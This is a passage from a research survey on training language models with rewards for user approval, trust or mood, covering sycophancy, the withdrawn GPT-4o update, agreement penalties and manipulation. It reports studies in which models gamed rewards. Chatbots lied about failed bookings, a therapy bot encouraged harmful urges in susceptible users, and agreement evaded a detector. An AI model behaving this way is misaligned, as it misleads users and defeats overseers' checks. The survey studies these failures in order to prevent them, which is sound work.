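DeepSeek was more cautious with rewards based on preferences. It used them only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of R1's training, because it had found that more steps with them could lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Over the whole stage, R1's AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its accuracy on a maths competition rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%.

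### Users' ratings and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. *Sycophancy* usually means agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief when it is false or unsound. OpenAI also applied the word to the way the model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

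According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on a weighted combination of signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thinks the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

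The account doesn't give the weights, but an invented example shows how several small additions can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives an honest response 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings average 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings are added with a weight of 0.25, the honest response still leads by 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.075. If the developer adds another signal that favors the flattering response by the same amount, also with a weight of 0.25, the flattering response leads by 0.05, a problem that testing each signal separately would have missed.

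The effect of the ratings is hard to isolate in this case because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data. The company says each change had looked beneficial by itself. It also says that remembered details about a user can sometimes make sycophancy worse, although it has no evidence that memory does so in general.

Before the launch, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. No test in the launch process specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

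The trial with users was a weak check on this reward because OpenAI judged it by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If a model has learned to get more thumbs-up ratings by flattering people, the flattery will look like an improvement in a test based on the same ratings. A test of an attitude term needs at least one measure that doesn't rise just because users' attitudes improve, such as the accuracy of the model's answers to users who are mistaken.

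### Rewards for a simulated user's mood

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to comfort people, basing the reward entirely on the emotion of a simulated user played by a second language model. Each simulated user had a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulated user updated an emotion score between 0 and 100. The conversation ended when the user's emotional goal was met, when the score fell to zero or after ten turns. The reward was the final score divided by 100.

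Strictly, this replaces the task reward instead of adding to it. The training prompt stated that the model's aim was to improve a friend's mood or to become closer to that friend. The second aim concerns the friend's attitude towards the model itself.

The model's average emotion score on a benchmark of such conversations rose from 13.3 to 79.2. The share that ended with a very low score fell from 76% to 9%. The researchers also tested other abilities:

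| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Final emotion score in supportive conversations | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Final emotion score in everyday conversations | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| Maths problems | 77.8 | 76.6 |
| Coding problems | 26.7 | 28.0 |
| Following instructions | 70.4 | 68.6 |

The last three rows suggest that the model kept most of its general ability. The first two are less informative, because the same language model played the users in training and testing. Wang, Ma and colleagues call the emotion scores "verifiable" because the simulator derives them from the user's personality, goals and conversation in explicit steps. This makes the scores easier to inspect, but it doesn't show that a real person would feel the same. The researchers do cite evidence that the simulator's scores correlate with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships.

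They also had a language model label the strategies in each reply. Praise and deep empathy became much more common during training, while advice remained rare. Advice lowered the simulated user's mood at the start of training but later raised it in the best version, so the model may have learned when to offer advice. The higher scores did not come simply from longer replies. But none of these measures shows whether the praise was deserved, or whether the model reassured someone with a bad plan.

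In one experiment, the model performed much worse after training with simulated users who revealed less about their feelings and accepted 33% of its strategies instead of 52%. The best version trained this way scored 66.4 on the original benchmark, compared with 79.2 for the model trained with the easier users. It also scored lower when tested with the more demanding users, at 44.7 compared with 59.6. The researchers suggest that reserved users gave the model too little feedback to learn from.

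### Choosing whose reaction counts, and when

A developer who wants to reward approval has to choose whose approval to use. Users know what they wanted but may not know whether the answer is right. Experts can check that, but they don't know how the user felt about the answer. Ratings in an app come only from people who choose to give them. A simulated user can score every response, but its scores are only as accurate as its model of people. Because these sources have different errors, a developer can train on one and keep another for testing.

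The timing of a rating also matters, because someone who asks for help with a program may give a thumbs-up before running it and regret this a minute later. In its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A later rating can reflect whether the advice worked, but fewer people will give one, and other events will have influenced it.

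In a long conversation, a reward for mood can also become a reward for engagement, depending on when it is given. Suppose the developer adds up the emotion score, on a scale from 0 to 1, after every turn. A chat that keeps someone at 0.8 for ten turns earns 8, while one that solves their problem and brings them to 1 in three turns earns at most 3. If only the final score counts, the first chat earns 0.8 and the second earns 1. A reward for time spent or messages sent would have the same fault as the summed score, since it also rewards keeping the conversation going.

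### Adding, capping or gating approval

The developer must then decide how approval combines with correctness. Take three possible responses to a factual question, with a reward of 1 for being correct. The approval bonus is twice the user's rating, and the developer can add it in full, cap it at 0.5, or pay it only for correct answers:

| Response | User's rating | Added in full | Capped at 0.5 | Only if correct |
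|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but blunt | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Correct and considerate | 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Wrong but flattering | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

When the bonus is added in full, the considerate answer earns the highest reward, but a model that hasn't yet produced that answer will learn to prefer the flattering wrong answer to the blunt correct one. The cap prevents this, but here it also removes the reward for being considerate. Giving the bonus only to correct answers avoids both problems, and Zhang, Li and colleagues do this with reasoning quality. However, this approach needs a reliable check of correctness, which doesn't exist for most conversations in which people want comfort or advice.

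The weight should depend on how much task reward the developer is willing to lose. If the bonus lies between 0 and 1 and has a weight of w, the loss can't exceed w, by the same argument that limits the trust term. The actual loss may be much smaller. DeepSeek's language term has a weight of 1, so the limit is as large as the reward for a correct answer if that reward is also 1, but the measured loss was slight. Developers can find the actual loss by training with several weights and comparing accuracy.

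GRPO complicates this choice because dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the weight. Suppose the model writes four correct responses, in which 100%, 90%, 90% and 80% of the words are in the target language. Their rewards differ only in the language term, and the division turns the best response's lead of 0.1 over the average into a training signal of about 1.4. If the developer cuts the weight to a tenth, the standard deviation also falls to a tenth, so the signal is still 1.4. In a group with two correct and two wrong responses and no other differences, a correct response gets a signal of only 1.

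The weight therefore limits the bonus only in groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. As the model improves, more groups consist entirely of correct answers, and the bonus determines more of what the model learns. When every answer in a group is wrong, a bonus given regardless of correctness trains the model to give the wrong answers that people like best, while a bonus given only for correct answers has no effect. If the developer subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the weight limits the bonus in every group.

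## Penalising agreement with users' false beliefs

A reward can favour agreement before a developer adds any term for approval. People who compare two responses may prefer the one that agrees with the user, and a reward model trained on their choices then scores agreement more highly. Users' ratings probably had a similar effect in OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update. The developer can remove this advantage with a shaping term. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on such a reward makes a model agree more often with false beliefs, and derive the smallest penalty that prevents the increase.

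### When training increases agreement

The analysis covers prompts in which the user states or implies something false. In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. Let A be 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it.

With the usual KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. It equals one divided by the coefficient on the KL penalty, whereas Chu uses β for the coefficient itself.

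Let p be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with the user. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over those agreeing responses, and m₀ the average over the correcting ones. After training, the share that agrees is

p m₁ / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀)

This is larger than p exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any behaviour that can be scored. Training changes the average score by the covariance between the score and e^(βr) under the starting model, divided by the average of e^(βr).

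Suppose the starting model agrees 40% of the time, β is 2, and the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0.5 for correcting. Then m₁ = e² ≈ 7.39 and m₀ = e ≈ 2.72, and training raises agreement to

0.4 × 7.39 / (0.4 × 7.39 + 0.6 × 2.72) ≈ 64%

How often the model ends up agreeing depends on how often it agreed at the start, as well as on the rewards. If it agreed 1% of the time at the start, the same rewards would raise that to just under 3%.

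When β is small, the condition reduces to comparing average rewards, so agreement rises if agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones. With a larger β, which means stronger training, a few very high rewards can reverse the result. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% score 3. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.3, and with β = 0.5 it rises from 40% to 45%. With β = 2 it falls to 11%, because training favours the few corrections that score 3.

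Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating N responses and keeping the one with the highest score. This *best-of-N* selection depends only on how the responses rank, so a reward gap of 0.01 would have the same effect as a gap of 0.5. In the first example, every agreeing response outranks every correction, so the best of four agrees unless all four are corrections. The probability that it agrees is therefore 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87%.

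### From people's comparisons to a reward gap

Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the difference between two responses' rewards equals the log-odds that people prefer one to the other. Under this assumption, if an agreeing response scores 0.5 higher than a correcting one, people choose it about 62% of the time. Only comparisons between these two kinds of response can create this gap. If the model fits people's choices exactly, the average gap equals the average log-odds over those comparisons.

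Weak training can reduce agreement even when agreeing responses win most comparisons, because log-odds give great weight to one-sided results. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10%, perhaps because they are absurd, win only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are about −0.09, so weak training would slightly reduce agreement.

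A reward model can also learn to favour agreement from data that covers both sides of a debate equally, if people prefer responses that support whatever the user has said. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people may prefer these responses because agreement feels kinder or because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture that if shared mistakes are an important cause, the bias should be stronger when people rate answers to their own questions.

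### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

Shapira and colleagues consider only policies that agree with users' false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. They choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the trained policy, to keep as much as possible of what the model learned in training.

That policy multiplies the probability of every agreeing response by the same factor and rescales the rest. Subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward of every agreeing response has exactly this effect, since it replaces m₁ with m₁e^(−βλ). Agreement then returns to p when m₁e^(−βλ) = m₀, which gives

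λ = max{0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)}

The logarithm is natural. The maximum sets the penalty to zero when training wouldn't have increased agreement. The corrected reward is r − λA on prompts with a false belief and r on all others, so in R + F notation, the shaping term is F = −λA.

In the example, λ = ½ log(7.39/2.72) = 0.5. An agreeing response now scores 0.5, the same as a correction, and agreement stays at 40%. The average of the original reward falls from 0.82 to 0.70, but that reward scored agreement too highly, so the drop isn't evidence of worse performance. The penalty doesn't change the odds between any two agreeing responses or any two corrections, so whatever else the reward model has learned about good writing still applies.

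Subtracting the difference in average reward is simpler, but the resulting penalty can be far too small. Suppose corrections still score 0.5, while half the agreeing responses score 0 and half score 2. The difference in averages is still 0.5, but subtracting 0.5 leaves agreement at 71%, because training favours the responses that score 2. The formula gives a penalty of about 1.16. The right penalty also depends on β, so the developer has to recalculate it after changing the strength of training.

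Calculating λ for each prompt takes a lot of computation, and the values may not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that holds *average* agreement at its starting level, which is a weaker guarantee. Suppose a second prompt has the opposite rewards, 0.5 for agreeing and 1 for correcting. Training without a penalty raises agreement to 64% on the first prompt and lowers it to 20% on the second, for an average of 42%. A single penalty of about 0.05 brings the average back to 40%, but the model still agrees 62% of the time on the first prompt. If the first prompt is about medicine and the second is about film trivia, the model agrees with the false medical belief more often than it did before training, even though the average is unchanged.

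### Agreement that was already there

The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but doesn't remove what is already present. In the worked example, the model still endorses the false belief 40% of the time. A larger penalty, λ = 1, would reduce agreement to about 20%, but it would no longer be the smallest change that meets the condition, so the developer would have to justify its size in some other way.

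How much this limitation matters depends on when models become sycophantic. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. *Supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model imitates example responses, comes before preference training. By the end of that stage, every model had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

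One of the larger increases was for the model Tülu 3, which sided with the user on a benchmark of opinion questions 72% of the time before fine-tuning, 85% after it and 92% after preference training. The users' opinions were not necessarily false. A penalty that worked perfectly during preference training would have kept the figure at 85%. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should also change the data used in the earlier stages.

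### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured reward gaps on questions from existing tests of factual knowledge. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user asked whether the model was sure of its first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the responses.

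On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, responses that agreed with the user's mistake had a higher average score than responses that corrected it. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Part of the gap may reflect style, because a model told to support someone may also sound warmer or more confident, and the comparison didn't control for tone or length.

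Next, they tested whether the sign of the gap predicts behaviour. A different language model wrote N responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best. As N grew, agreement rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one, as the theory predicts. The second language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. The experiments didn't test the penalty, so its effects on a real model's agreement and other behaviour are still unmeasured.

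Evidence from the comparisons themselves is more mixed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large sets of human preferences and asked whether the response people chose was more validating than the one they rejected. This table shows how much more often it was more validating than less validating, in percentage points:

| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
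|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for validation is weak, and it is often strongest where the user is right. This makes it less likely that people simply like flattery, but a reward model trained on many valid claims could still learn that agreement is good in general and apply this to false ones. In the Chatbot Arena data, the preference for validation is also strong for invalid moral claims, where validation does harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these datasets, so they can't say how much the preference would affect a model's behaviour.

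Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily remove the bias. In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One set of instructions told the grader to favour responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, they trained a small model with instructions that emphasised the value, and again with instructions that favoured its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the instructions emphasised the values and 36.9% when they favoured the opposites. The researchers chose values that seemed likely to cause trouble, so the difference shows that the problem can occur but doesn't indicate how common it is.

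### A penalty read from inside the reward model

Developers had tried penalties of this kind before the theory existed. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic responses from the reward model's internal activity. They subtracted λ times the probe's score from the reward, choosing λ so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the reward among responses to the same prompt.

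To test it, they asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, telling it in some prompts that the user liked the poem and in others that the user disliked it. They judged the feedback more sycophantic the more its tone depended on the user's opinion. When they used the original reward to pick the best of up to 32 responses, sycophancy increased with the number of responses, but with the penalty it decreased.

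A second reward model reduced sycophancy even without a penalty, and adding the penalty reduced it further. Under Shapira and colleagues' condition, the right penalty for that reward model would probably have been zero, but Papadatos and Freedman wanted to reduce sycophancy, not just stop it from growing. They only selected among finished responses and never trained a language model against the probe, so the model had no chance to learn to evade it. They left for later work how much the penalty harms other abilities.

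### Rewards that compare a model with itself

In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) record a model's answer to a question without pressure from the user, then reward it for giving the same answer when the user claims authority or insists. This avoids deciding directly whether the user is wrong. Each question comes with two opposing sets of evidence, and the model is rewarded for matching the answer it gave for the same evidence without pressure, so it can't earn the full reward by repeating one position.

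The model could still avoid taking any position, so the reward also includes a term for committing to what the evidence supports when that contradicts the user, and a penalty for hedging or endorsing the user's opinion. A further term rewards correct answers in maths and physics. Even so, without extra safeguards the model drifted towards short, noncommittal replies. Mohsin and colleagues prevented this by first fine-tuning the model on answers it had given without user pressure and by using a strong KL penalty.

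The combined reward reduced sycophancy in five models. On a separate benchmark, it reduced the models' tendency to adopt a user's wrong answer by up to 17 percentage points, although training had not included that kind of pressure. But if the model's answer without pressure is wrong, the method rewards the model for keeping it. The penalty for endorsing the user's opinion also applies when the evidence supports the user, so the other reward terms have to outweigh it.

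Another method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than expected. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, adapt the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a scoring rule for surveys in which nobody can check the answers. For each true-or-false question, the model writes 64 responses. Each gives an answer and predicts what percentage of people would say "true". The main part of the score is

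log(actual share of the 64 that gave this answer / predicted share)

where the predicted share is a geometric mean of the predictions. If 70% of the responses say "true" and all of them predicted 60%, a "true" answer earns log(0.7/0.6) ≈ 0.15 and a "false" answer earns log(0.3/0.4) ≈ −0.29. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

This favours honesty because a belief is also evidence about what others believe. Someone who thinks a claim is true usually expects more people to say so than someone who thinks it false. An honest answer therefore tends to be more common than the whole group predicted, while an answer copied from the user carries no such information. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a large group, copying the user earns less on average than answering honestly, provided the predictions are accurate. They don't prove that training will reduce sycophancy.

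In their main experiment it did. User pressure originally changed 23% of a small model's answers, and after training it changed 4%. Accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The alternatives below use the correct answers:

| Training method | Needs correct answers? | Answers changed by pressure | Training compute (10¹⁷ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | No | 4% | 9.4 |
| Reward for correctness | Yes | 5% | 6.9 |
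| Fine-tuning on synthetic examples | Yes | 1% | 0.1 |

A developer who has correct answers can therefore use a much simpler method to get a similar result at about an eightieth of the cost. The truth serum is meant for questions without known answers, but it is less reliable than the table suggests. On the same questions, three of four other small models showed no significant improvement. The fourth began giving the same answer whatever the user said, so the researchers had to pick an earlier version by hand. The score is also zero when all 64 responses agree, even if they are all wrong, and it can't distinguish a group that always tells the truth from one that always says the opposite. Like the method of Mohsin and colleagues, the truth serum can bring out what a model believes but can't establish whether the belief is true.

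### Agreement the detector misses

The agreement penalty needs a detector for A, but a language model can endorse a belief without saying so. It can accept the premise of a question, leave out an objection, or praise the user's reasoning and then change the subject.

Suppose that in the worked example, 30% of the starting responses agree openly, 10% agree in a way the detector misses, and 60% correct the user. The developer calculates λ from the detector's output and gets about 0.39. After training, undetected agreement has grown from 10% to 22% because it keeps its full reward, bringing total agreement to 52%. The penalty still seems to have worked, because the detector flags 30% of responses, as it did before training. This can happen without the model intending to deceive, since training favours agreeing responses that escape the penalty. Shapira and colleagues warn that training against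 an imperfect detector can exploit its errors in this way, so a developer should measure the result with a different detector or with human readers.

### Users who are right

The penalty should apply only when the user's belief is false, so someone has to decide which beliefs are false. This can be hard even in test data. One prompt used by Shapira and colleagues suggests blue when asking for the model's favourite colour, but the question has no factually correct answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sort claims into seven groups, including contested claims, religious or value-based claims, and personal experiences that nobody else can check. Their automated grader matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 responses, so about one label in twelve would still be disputed.

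If a developer mislabels a true belief as false, the penalty makes the model less likely to agree with a user who is right. Suppose the starting model agrees with a true belief 80% of the time, again with rewards of 1 for agreeing and 0.5 for contradicting and β = 2. Training without a penalty would raise agreement to 92%, but mistakenly applying the larger penalty of 1 would lower it to 60%. The same penalty halves agreement with the false belief in the earlier example, so its overall value depends on how many labels are wrong.

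When Papadatos and Freedman trained their sycophancy probe only on opinion questions, it learned to penalise all agreement, including agreement that the earth is round. They added examples in which the user was right and labelled agreeing with that user as acceptable.

Correct labels may not be enough, because a model can learn a general habit of resisting users. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested two things a good model should do: keep a correct answer when the user objects without giving a reason, and change a wrong answer after receiving evidence for the right one.

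Ma and colleagues trained models to resist unsupported objections, using pairs of preferred and rejected responses. On a fact-checking dataset, one 8-billion-parameter model then gave in 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its own mistakes in response to evidence about 49 to 54 points less often. On another dataset, the same model improved on both measures. Training on both skills together helped, but in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset the two still did not improve together. The researchers also found that many of the same internal components drive both giving in and correcting mistakes, which may explain why it is hard to suppress one alone.

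*Room to Reconsider* (2026) suggests that an objection, even without evidence, can help a model find its own mistake if the model has room to reason before replying. It also reports that the conflict between resisting pressure and correcting errors depends on the length of the reply. Penalising a model every time it changes its answer would discourage these corrections too. Where developers know the right answer, they can avoid this by rewarding a correct final answer, whether or not it agrees with the user.

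## Testing whether the system earns the attitude or manipulates it

A penalty on agreement blocks one way for a language model to win approval it hasn't earned, but others remain. An attitude term rewards a state of mind regardless of what produced it. In the Beta model, that means rewarding accuracy, but real people's trust also responds to flattery, apologies and what a system leaves out, so the same term can reward those too.

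Repairing trust after a mistake is an ordinary case in which a robot could either earn trust or manipulate it. Wacquez and colleagues want robots to detect a breakdown in trust and choose a suitable response, such as an apology, an explanation or a change in behaviour. A robot rewarded for gaining trust might give a false excuse instead.

A system earns trust if a person trusts it more because it works better or because they better understand when to rely on it. It manipulates the person if it raises their trust without giving them a good reason to trust it more, for example by hiding a failure or giving undeserved praise.

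### The argument that attitude terms invite manipulation

The argument has four premises:

1. The system can influence the attitude by means other than doing its job well.
2. At least one of those means costs less than doing the job well.
3. Training finds it.
4. The measure that sets the reward gives the same score either way.

If all four hold, training favours manipulation. Each can fail, so a designer has to check them for the system in question.

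### Influence without better performance

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested the first premise in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute from an online forum whose members had judged them to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed their actions or sided with the forum. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Endorsement had these effects, compared with criticism:

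| | Imagined disputes | Own conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Participants also rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In two experiments, including the one on real conflicts, they reported 6 to 8% more trust in the system's ability and 6 to 9% more in its integrity, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. A reward for trust would therefore have favoured the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

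In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict is a reason to think the endorsement was undeserved. In the real conflicts, Cheng and colleagues heard only one side, so some participants may have been right. The researchers also did not include a neutral reply for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

People may discount flattery when they expect it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants decisions of 30 kinds, such as how to invest money or how much to give to another person. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot made 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet the choices of people with opposite leanings were 0.22 standard deviations closer together after a chat than without one. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected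 the choices to move apart.

Some participants talked to a version instructed to be more sycophantic. This weakened the convergence, but choices still didn't move further apart than without a chat. Participants found this version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

Cheng and colleagues compare endorsement with criticism in personal conflicts, while Conlon and Schwardmann compare a chatbot with no chatbot, mostly on less personal choices. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people allow for the sycophancy they are used to and react only to more than that. If so, training on approval is risky because it can push a system past what its users expect. But the ratings in their study also suggest that beyond some point extra flattery lowers approval, so a reward for approval would stop encouraging it.

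### A cheaper route

Suppose a delivery robot leaves a parcel in the wrong room. Going back to correct the mistake costs 3 in task reward and raises trust by 0.2. Denying the mistake costs nothing and raises trust by 0.1. If the trust term pays w for each unit of trust, the robot gets

correcting the mistake: 0.2w − 3

denying it: 0.1w

The robot gets more reward from the denial when w is below 30 and from the correction when w is above 30. A larger weight on trust can therefore make the robot more honest, if honest work raises trust more than the excuse does.

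Sometimes a system can't do the task a user gives it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated users who asked a chatbot to book a ticket. The booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback if the chatbot mentioned the error and positive feedback if it claimed success. After training on this feedback, the chatbot lied about the booking or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

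The lie would earn less reward if users gave feedback after finding out that they had no ticket. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about clickbait, which wins a recommender system a click today but loses users' trust later. Optimizing over a longer period therefore leads the system to avoid clickbait, which it would choose if only the next click counted. A developer can also change the incentives directly, for example by rewarding honest error reports.

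### Whether training finds the route

Williams and colleagues took a safety-trained language model that behaved well in almost all of their test situations and trained it on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs or stealing, and gave good ratings if it encouraged them to act on those urges. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

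The users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. The descriptions of susceptible users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, although the result held without an explicit hint. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and didn't lead to significantly more harm than training on one or two turns.

That work dates from November 2024 and used models with up to 27 billion parameters. Five months later, OpenAI released and then withdrew a GPT-4o update that included ratings from real users among several changes. The incentive hasn't made models steadily worse, however. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

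Sycophancy in a finished model also doesn't prove that training for approval caused it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four leading models factual questions together with a user's false claim. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The false claim changed the answers about equally often in both cases. The models also adopted false claims from other sources, especially ones that seemed reliable. At least part of sycophancy may therefore be a general tendency to give unsupported claims too much weight. To show that an attitude term in the reward caused a model's sycophancy, a designer has to compare models trained with and without that term.

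### Why the score looks the same

A thumbs-up is recorded as the same number whether the booking is real or imaginary. Asking people whether a system is honest may not distinguish the two cases either, because participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the sycophantic systems as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

Standard tests can miss the difference too. The training by Williams and colleagues often left scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity unchanged. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the harmful therapy chatbot scored the same as the original model. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data.

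The fourth premise concerns only the measure that sets the reward, and another measure may do better. A language model that read the conversations could usually spot harmful replies in the therapy setting but often missed subtler ones in the booking setting. When Williams and colleagues used a language model this way to filter the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying but learned to steer people away from booking. A measure that detects manipulation may therefore become less useful once it is part of training.

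### Task rewards can lead to manipulation too

A designer can't prevent manipulation just by leaving attitudes out of the reward. Guo and colleagues' search robot gave false advice when it had no trust bonus, because doing so helped with the mission. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) gives an example in which the robot exploits its partner.

A robot and a person set a table in two rounds. Each can carry up to two plates per round, but they can't both carry plates in the same round. Both want more plates on the table, but each would rather the other carried them. The robot's reward is the final number of plates, minus 0.2 times the square of the number it carries in each round. The person's reward has the same form, with 0.25 in place of 0.2.

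If the person knows the robot's effort cost, the robot carries two plates in each round. It gets 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4, and the person gets 4. If the person instead has to infer the cost from the robot's behavior, the number of plates it carries becomes evidence. A second plate is worth 1 and adds three times the cost factor to the robot's effort cost (2² − 1² = 3), so a robot that simply does what is best for itself carries two plates only if its factor is below 1/3. If the robot brings just one in the first round, the person concludes that carrying takes it a lot of effort and brings two plates in the second. Only three plates reach the table, but the robot gets 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, while the person gets 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2.

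This robot's reward doesn't refer to trust. The trick works because the person assumes the robot isn't trying to influence them. Losey and Sadigh found that a person who had strong prior reasons to expect a low cost, and who allowed for the possibility of a trick, wasn't fooled, and the robot carried all four plates.

They also had ten people balance a simulated pole on a cart with a program's help. In one version, the program began by tipping the pole over. People then did more of the work, and wrongly concluded that keeping the pole upright wasn't the program's goal. They felt they understood its goal about equally well in both versions. The researchers had chosen this strategy and treated people's involvement as part of the program's goal, so the experiment shows that a program can mislead people in this way, but doesn't show that a task reward would lead it to do so. Such influence can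 also be useful, for example in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much leaves the patient with too little to do.

R alone can reward a system for misleading someone only when doing so helps with the task, whereas an attitude term can reward it even when the deception doesn't help. But the term can also outweigh an existing reason to deceive, as the trust bonus did for about half of the search robot's false advice. The designer therefore has to measure how much manipulation occurs both with and without the term.

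### Whose approval counts after the system has changed it

Approval is even harder to interpret if the system changes what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues extend the standard model of a task so that the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can alter. In their example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who at first rates this −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates it 100.

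A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if there are at least three steps, because ratings of −100, +100 and +100 add up to a gain. Looking further ahead therefore encourages manipulation here, although it discouraged clickbait. If only Bob's final preferences count, converting him is worthwhile even in a single step, but by his original preferences the system should never do it. Adding Bob's state of mind to the state lets the system predict how his preferences will change, but the designer still has to decide which of them to satisfy.

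Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to judge a system that can change people's preferences, and all of them either allow influence that people may object to or are too cautious. Relying on a person's initial preferences can lock them in. In one example, Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, and the system keeps him one. Forbidding all influence would rule out a good tutor or therapist. One of their own proposals accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have, and for Bob, only doing nothing meets that test.

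### Rewarding well-being instead of approval

Another response is to keep rewarding the system for how people fare but to measure that later. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that every language model provider should offer an optional mode that aims at users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. Users could choose whether the model carries out requests, helps them work through problems or challenges them as a coach would. When the model disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it.

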